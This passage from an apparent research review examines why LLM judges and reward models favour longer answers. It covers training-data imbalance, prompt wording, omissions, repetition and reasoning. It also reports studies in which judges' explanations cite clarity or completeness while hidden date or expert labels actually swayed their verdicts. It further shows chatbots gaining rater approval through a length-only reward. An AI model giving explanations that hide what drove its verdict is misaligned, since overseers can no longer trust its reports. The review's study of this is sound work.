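To find out why this happens, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confident each reward model was about each training pair. On most pairs its confidence stayed near zero, so it had learned little about them. Where it was confident, it mostly scored the longer answer higher, even on the pairs it got wrong. People's other reasons for choosing an answer probably vary from pair to pair and are hard to learn, while length is present in every pair and easy to learn.

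Balancing the data removed the correlation on two datasets, which is good evidence that the data caused it there. It also made the reward models less accurate. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly moved, so a surplus of long preferred answers can't be the only cause of length bias in reward models.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and trained chatbots with a reward for length alone:

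$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1. As in ordinary training, a penalty also kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour. A panel of 12 simulated raters, all built on OpenAI models, compared the chatbot's answers before and after training. With the length reward, the trained chatbot's answers won 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 on Stack and 64 on RLCD, compared with 58, 58 and 63 with an ordinary reward model.

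Other results in the same experiment show that the simulated raters didn't just count words. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT chatbot gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48 per cent, while the chatbot trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. On RLCD, removing the penalty for drifting lengthened answers from 98 tokens to 163, but the win rate fell from 64 to 51 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the chatbot had to reach the target by being more descriptive. The LLM raters apparently rewarded the added description rather than the token count.

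Later work supports the link between longer answers in preference data and reward models' preference for length. Hu and colleagues found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the longer answer was labelled worse, their reward models chose padded answers 15 percentage points less often.

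Training with a biased reward model teaches a chatbot to write longer answers, but none of these experiments shows that it also teaches the chatbot to prefer them when it acts as a judge. A cleaner test would have the same model judge the same expansion pairs before and after preference training. If the model already preferred padding before that training, the preference would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from the ordinary text that developers first train a model on.

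### What the instructions ask for

Some judges may favour long answers because they are prompted to value detail. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, whose default judge prompt lists six qualities to consider, including depth and "level of detail". The same prompt forbids the judge to let length influence the evaluation. A judge that rewards detail under this prompt follows one instruction at the expense of the other.

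The preference for length persists under a prompt that doesn't mention detail, which suggests that the wording isn't the main cause. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got their high length scores with Soumik's basic prompt, which asks only for a verdict with reasoning.

Soumik's data also allow a rough estimate of how much asking for completeness adds to the preference for length. The combined prompt's rubric asks about completeness, but its length score, averaged over the five judges, was only 0.03 higher than with the step-by-step prompt alone, or between one and two pairs out of 50. The two prompts also differ in that only the combined prompt used both orders, which could have affected the result.

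Telling LLM judges to ignore length may help, but the evidence is thin. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compare simulated job interviews, with the line "Do not consider conversation length as a factor" in the prompt. Longer interviews ranked very slightly lower, but interviews with longer individual utterances ranked higher, and this effect was stronger. The researchers conclude that the instruction works, but they report no run without it, so the judges might have been just as indifferent to total length anyway. The judges may also have taken the line literally, since it mentions the length of the conversation but not of each turn.

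Prompt wording can change verdicts in other ways. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs. Replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one reduced the judges' leniency from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent and left their accuracy about the same. The study did not measure length preference. Nobody seems to have published the simplest experiment, which would run one judge on the same expansion pairs with and without the words "level of detail" in its prompt.

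### Gaps that a longer rival exposes

Suppose a user asks how to store potatoes. One answer gives three correct tips. The other gives the same three, plus good advice to keep the potatoes away from onions and bad advice to wash them first, which makes them rot sooner. Anyone who compares the answers can see that the shorter one lacks two tips, but the comparison doesn't reveal that washing is a mistake.

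If this account is right, judges should favour longer answers more when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time. This preference should do the most harm when the extra points are plausible but wrong, and it should disappear when the longer answer has no extra points.

An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how readily GPT-4 faults answers for what they leave out. It compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and chose whichever came first. It chose one for covering dress code and language, which the other left out, but when the order was reversed, it chose the other for including points such as addressing people by their titles. Each answer did contain something the other lacked. GPT-4 did not question the accuracy of any tip when explaining either choice.

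The LLM judges in Contreras's study scored answers one at a time, and their ratings for responsiveness were only weakly related to length. This indirectly supports the idea that judges favor longer answers more when comparing answers than when scoring them individually. However, the studies that found a strong preference used different models and answers.

As described earlier, the accuracy of models judging answers about images fell to just above chance when the more informative answer was wrong in half the pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* also found that their verdicts depended more on the image in the pairs where the informative answer was wrong, so the judges did use the image to some extent, but not enough. Comparing two texts is easier than checking each claim against a picture. The result fits the explanation from omissions, but it would also fit if the judges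 simply liked information.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports an older result with the same ambiguity. A GPT-4 Turbo judge favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. The longer arguments may have raised points that the shorter ones did not answer, or the judge may have favoured length itself.

Soumik's expansion pairs are evidence that omissions from the shorter answers don't fully explain the preference for length. The expansions were meant to add no facts, yet three of the judges still leaned towards the longer version. But if some expansions did add an example or explanation, the original would have looked incomplete in comparison.

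### Repetition

A judge might also count a restated point as a new one. For the repetitive-list test mentioned earlier, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information. They put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

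| Judge | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 21 of 23 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 23 | 8.7% |

All three models are long out of date. The judges could tell when two answers were identical, since they always called a tie. But a preference for one position may have inflated the two high failure rates. In another test with pairs of similar answers, Claude-v1 chose the first answer 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 50 per cent of the time. The doubled list comes first in the example Zheng and colleagues print, and if that was the usual order, some of the failures had nothing to do with repetition.

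In that example, the question was about the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded answer defined transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both mentioned the rephrasing in their explanations and counted it as a strength. Only GPT-4 called it redundant. The weaker judges may therefore have detected the repetition without treating it as a fault, in which case they need a different standard of quality rather than a better ability to detect repetition.

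Stronger models have since done better on crude repetition. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, usually preferred the original answers to Hu and colleagues' tripled versions. A failure to spot repeated text therefore can't explain much of the preference for length in a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its high score on Soumik's pairs came from fluent elaboration, in which each sentence differs slightly from the last and can seem to add something new.

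### Verdicts without working

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. A judge that gives its verdict immediately can therefore do little computation to evaluate the answers, somewhat like a person in a hurry. Writing out intermediate steps first allows it to do more. If judges rely on length because they haven't checked the answers, their preference for longer ones should weaken when they reason before deciding.

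Reasoning helps judges catch errors. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders for a total of 20 trials, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Default, with a short explanation before the verdict | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
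| Compare with a reference solution | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, so it had the knowledge but followed the answers it was judging. But the default prompt also lists depth and level of detail among its criteria, while the other two name only correctness and helpfulness. The researchers don't discuss this difference, and some of the improvement may come from dropping the request for detail.

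This explanation accounts less well for padding, because checking padding turns up no errors. Soumik's step-by-step prompt also did not reduce the length score of any of the five judges.

The same prompt did reduce the preference for Markdown formatting, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. If length were just another surface cue that judges rely on when they reason too little, reasoning should have weakened both preferences. The contrast suggests these judges treat elaboration as part of an answer's content, so examining the content more closely gives them more reasons to rate it highly.

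Another possible reason is that judges call fewer ties after writing an analysis of each answer, but this can't be the general explanation. On MT-Bench, the step-by-step prompt reduced Claude's ties from 24 to 4 per cent but raised GPT-4o's from 4 to 11 per cent, and GPT-4o had the largest increase in length score.

Newer evidence on reasoning is indirect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, setting models to a lower reasoning effort had no measurable effect on their accuracy or leniency. The judges were already right 96.5 per cent of the time on average, which left little for extra reasoning to improve. More effort might help or hurt on the harder question of whether a well-written expansion deserves to win.

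### Why a judge's explanation doesn't reveal the cause

Judges usually explain their verdicts, but most of the causes of a preference for length would produce similar explanations. A judge could describe the longer answer as "more comprehensive" because it learned a preference for length in training, because its prompt instructed it to value detail, or because it detected an omission in the shorter answer.

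A more serious problem is that a judge's explanation may leave out what changed its verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) showed this in *The Silent Judge*, using labels unrelated to length. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers from ELI5 (a set of explanations from Reddit) and 100 pairs of short stories. Below the texts, they added a false label for each one, such as a date of 2025 or 1950, or a claim that an expert had written it. They then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged.

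| Judge and texts | First text chosen when labelled 2025 | First text chosen when labelled 1950 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Only the labels changed, so they must have caused the shifts, apart from any small variation between runs. Yet the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

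The judges' behaviour is somewhat reasonable, because a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. But a judge that took the date into account for this reason could have given that reason. However, the prompt for the judges' own explanations instructed them to consider correctness and clarity and to be brief, which encouraged them to write in those terms.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested six judges and found two partial exceptions. On the ELI5 explanations, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46 per cent of its verdicts and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in 57 per cent, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, they mentioned the date in 0 and 5 per cent of verdicts, and their verdicts shifted by 31 and 29 points. How often a judge mentions a cue is therefore a poor guide to how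 much the cue affects its verdicts.

None of this measures how often judges fail to mention length when it affects their verdicts. Detail is more closely related to length than clarity is to a date, so a judge that praises detail comes closer to naming the feature that may have swayed it. But judges also cited completeness when a date had decided the verdict, so praise for completeness is weak evidence that an answer won because it was complete. To identify the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the training data, the prompt or the amount of repetition, and check whether the verdicts change.

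### Judges that prefer shorter answers

A full explanation also has to account for judges that prefer shorter answers. Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for them on Soumik's pairs could be chance, but there is firmer evidence from machine translation.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, took professionally edited translations from English into ten languages and lengthened them from one segment of a document to five, with each segment a sentence or two long. They treat these translations as free of errors, so the scores should have stayed level. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the language. A minor error costs 4 points on that scale, so if the judge reported only minor errors, it reported roughly one nonexistent error for every two to nine segments added.

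Such false alarms can lead a judge to penalise length. If each segment has a chance $f$ of a false alarm, and each false alarm deducts $c$ points, a flawless text of $n$ segments loses $f\,c\,n$ points on average. More thorough checking could increase this loss if it raised $f$. Limited verification may thus help long answers by missing real errors, while overzealous verification hurts them.

Training data can also teach a preference for short text. Zhang and colleagues also studied two specialised scoring models trained on human ratings of translations, and these too gave lower scores to longer passages. For one of them, MetricX-24, the researchers traced the problem to a shortage of long, error-free examples in the training data. Making the model larger did not reliably help, but training it on errors relative to length brought its scores back in line with the human ones. Singhal and colleagues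 found the opposite bias, but in both cases its direction matched the imbalance in the training data. The MetricX-24 finding doesn't explain Gemini's scores, whose cause the researchers did not trace.

Instructions could also make a judge prefer the shorter answer if they ask it to look for faults, as the translation prompt did, or tell it to prefer brevity. So could noticing repetition, as when GPT-4 chose the shorter list. Gaps exposed by a longer rival can only help the longer answer, so this explanation allows the preference for length to disappear when there are no gaps to expose, but not reverse.

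Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered its scores for longer translations but clearly favoured the longer answers in Soumik's pairs. A general preference for length learned in training can't explain both results on its own, so something in the task must also matter. It may be the wording, since the translation prompt asked for errors and Soumik's asked for the better answer. It may also be the format, since Gemini scored each translation alone but compared the answers side by side. To separate the two, researchers could have Gemini score Soumik's answers one at a time, and then compare them in pairs with a prompt that asks only for errors.
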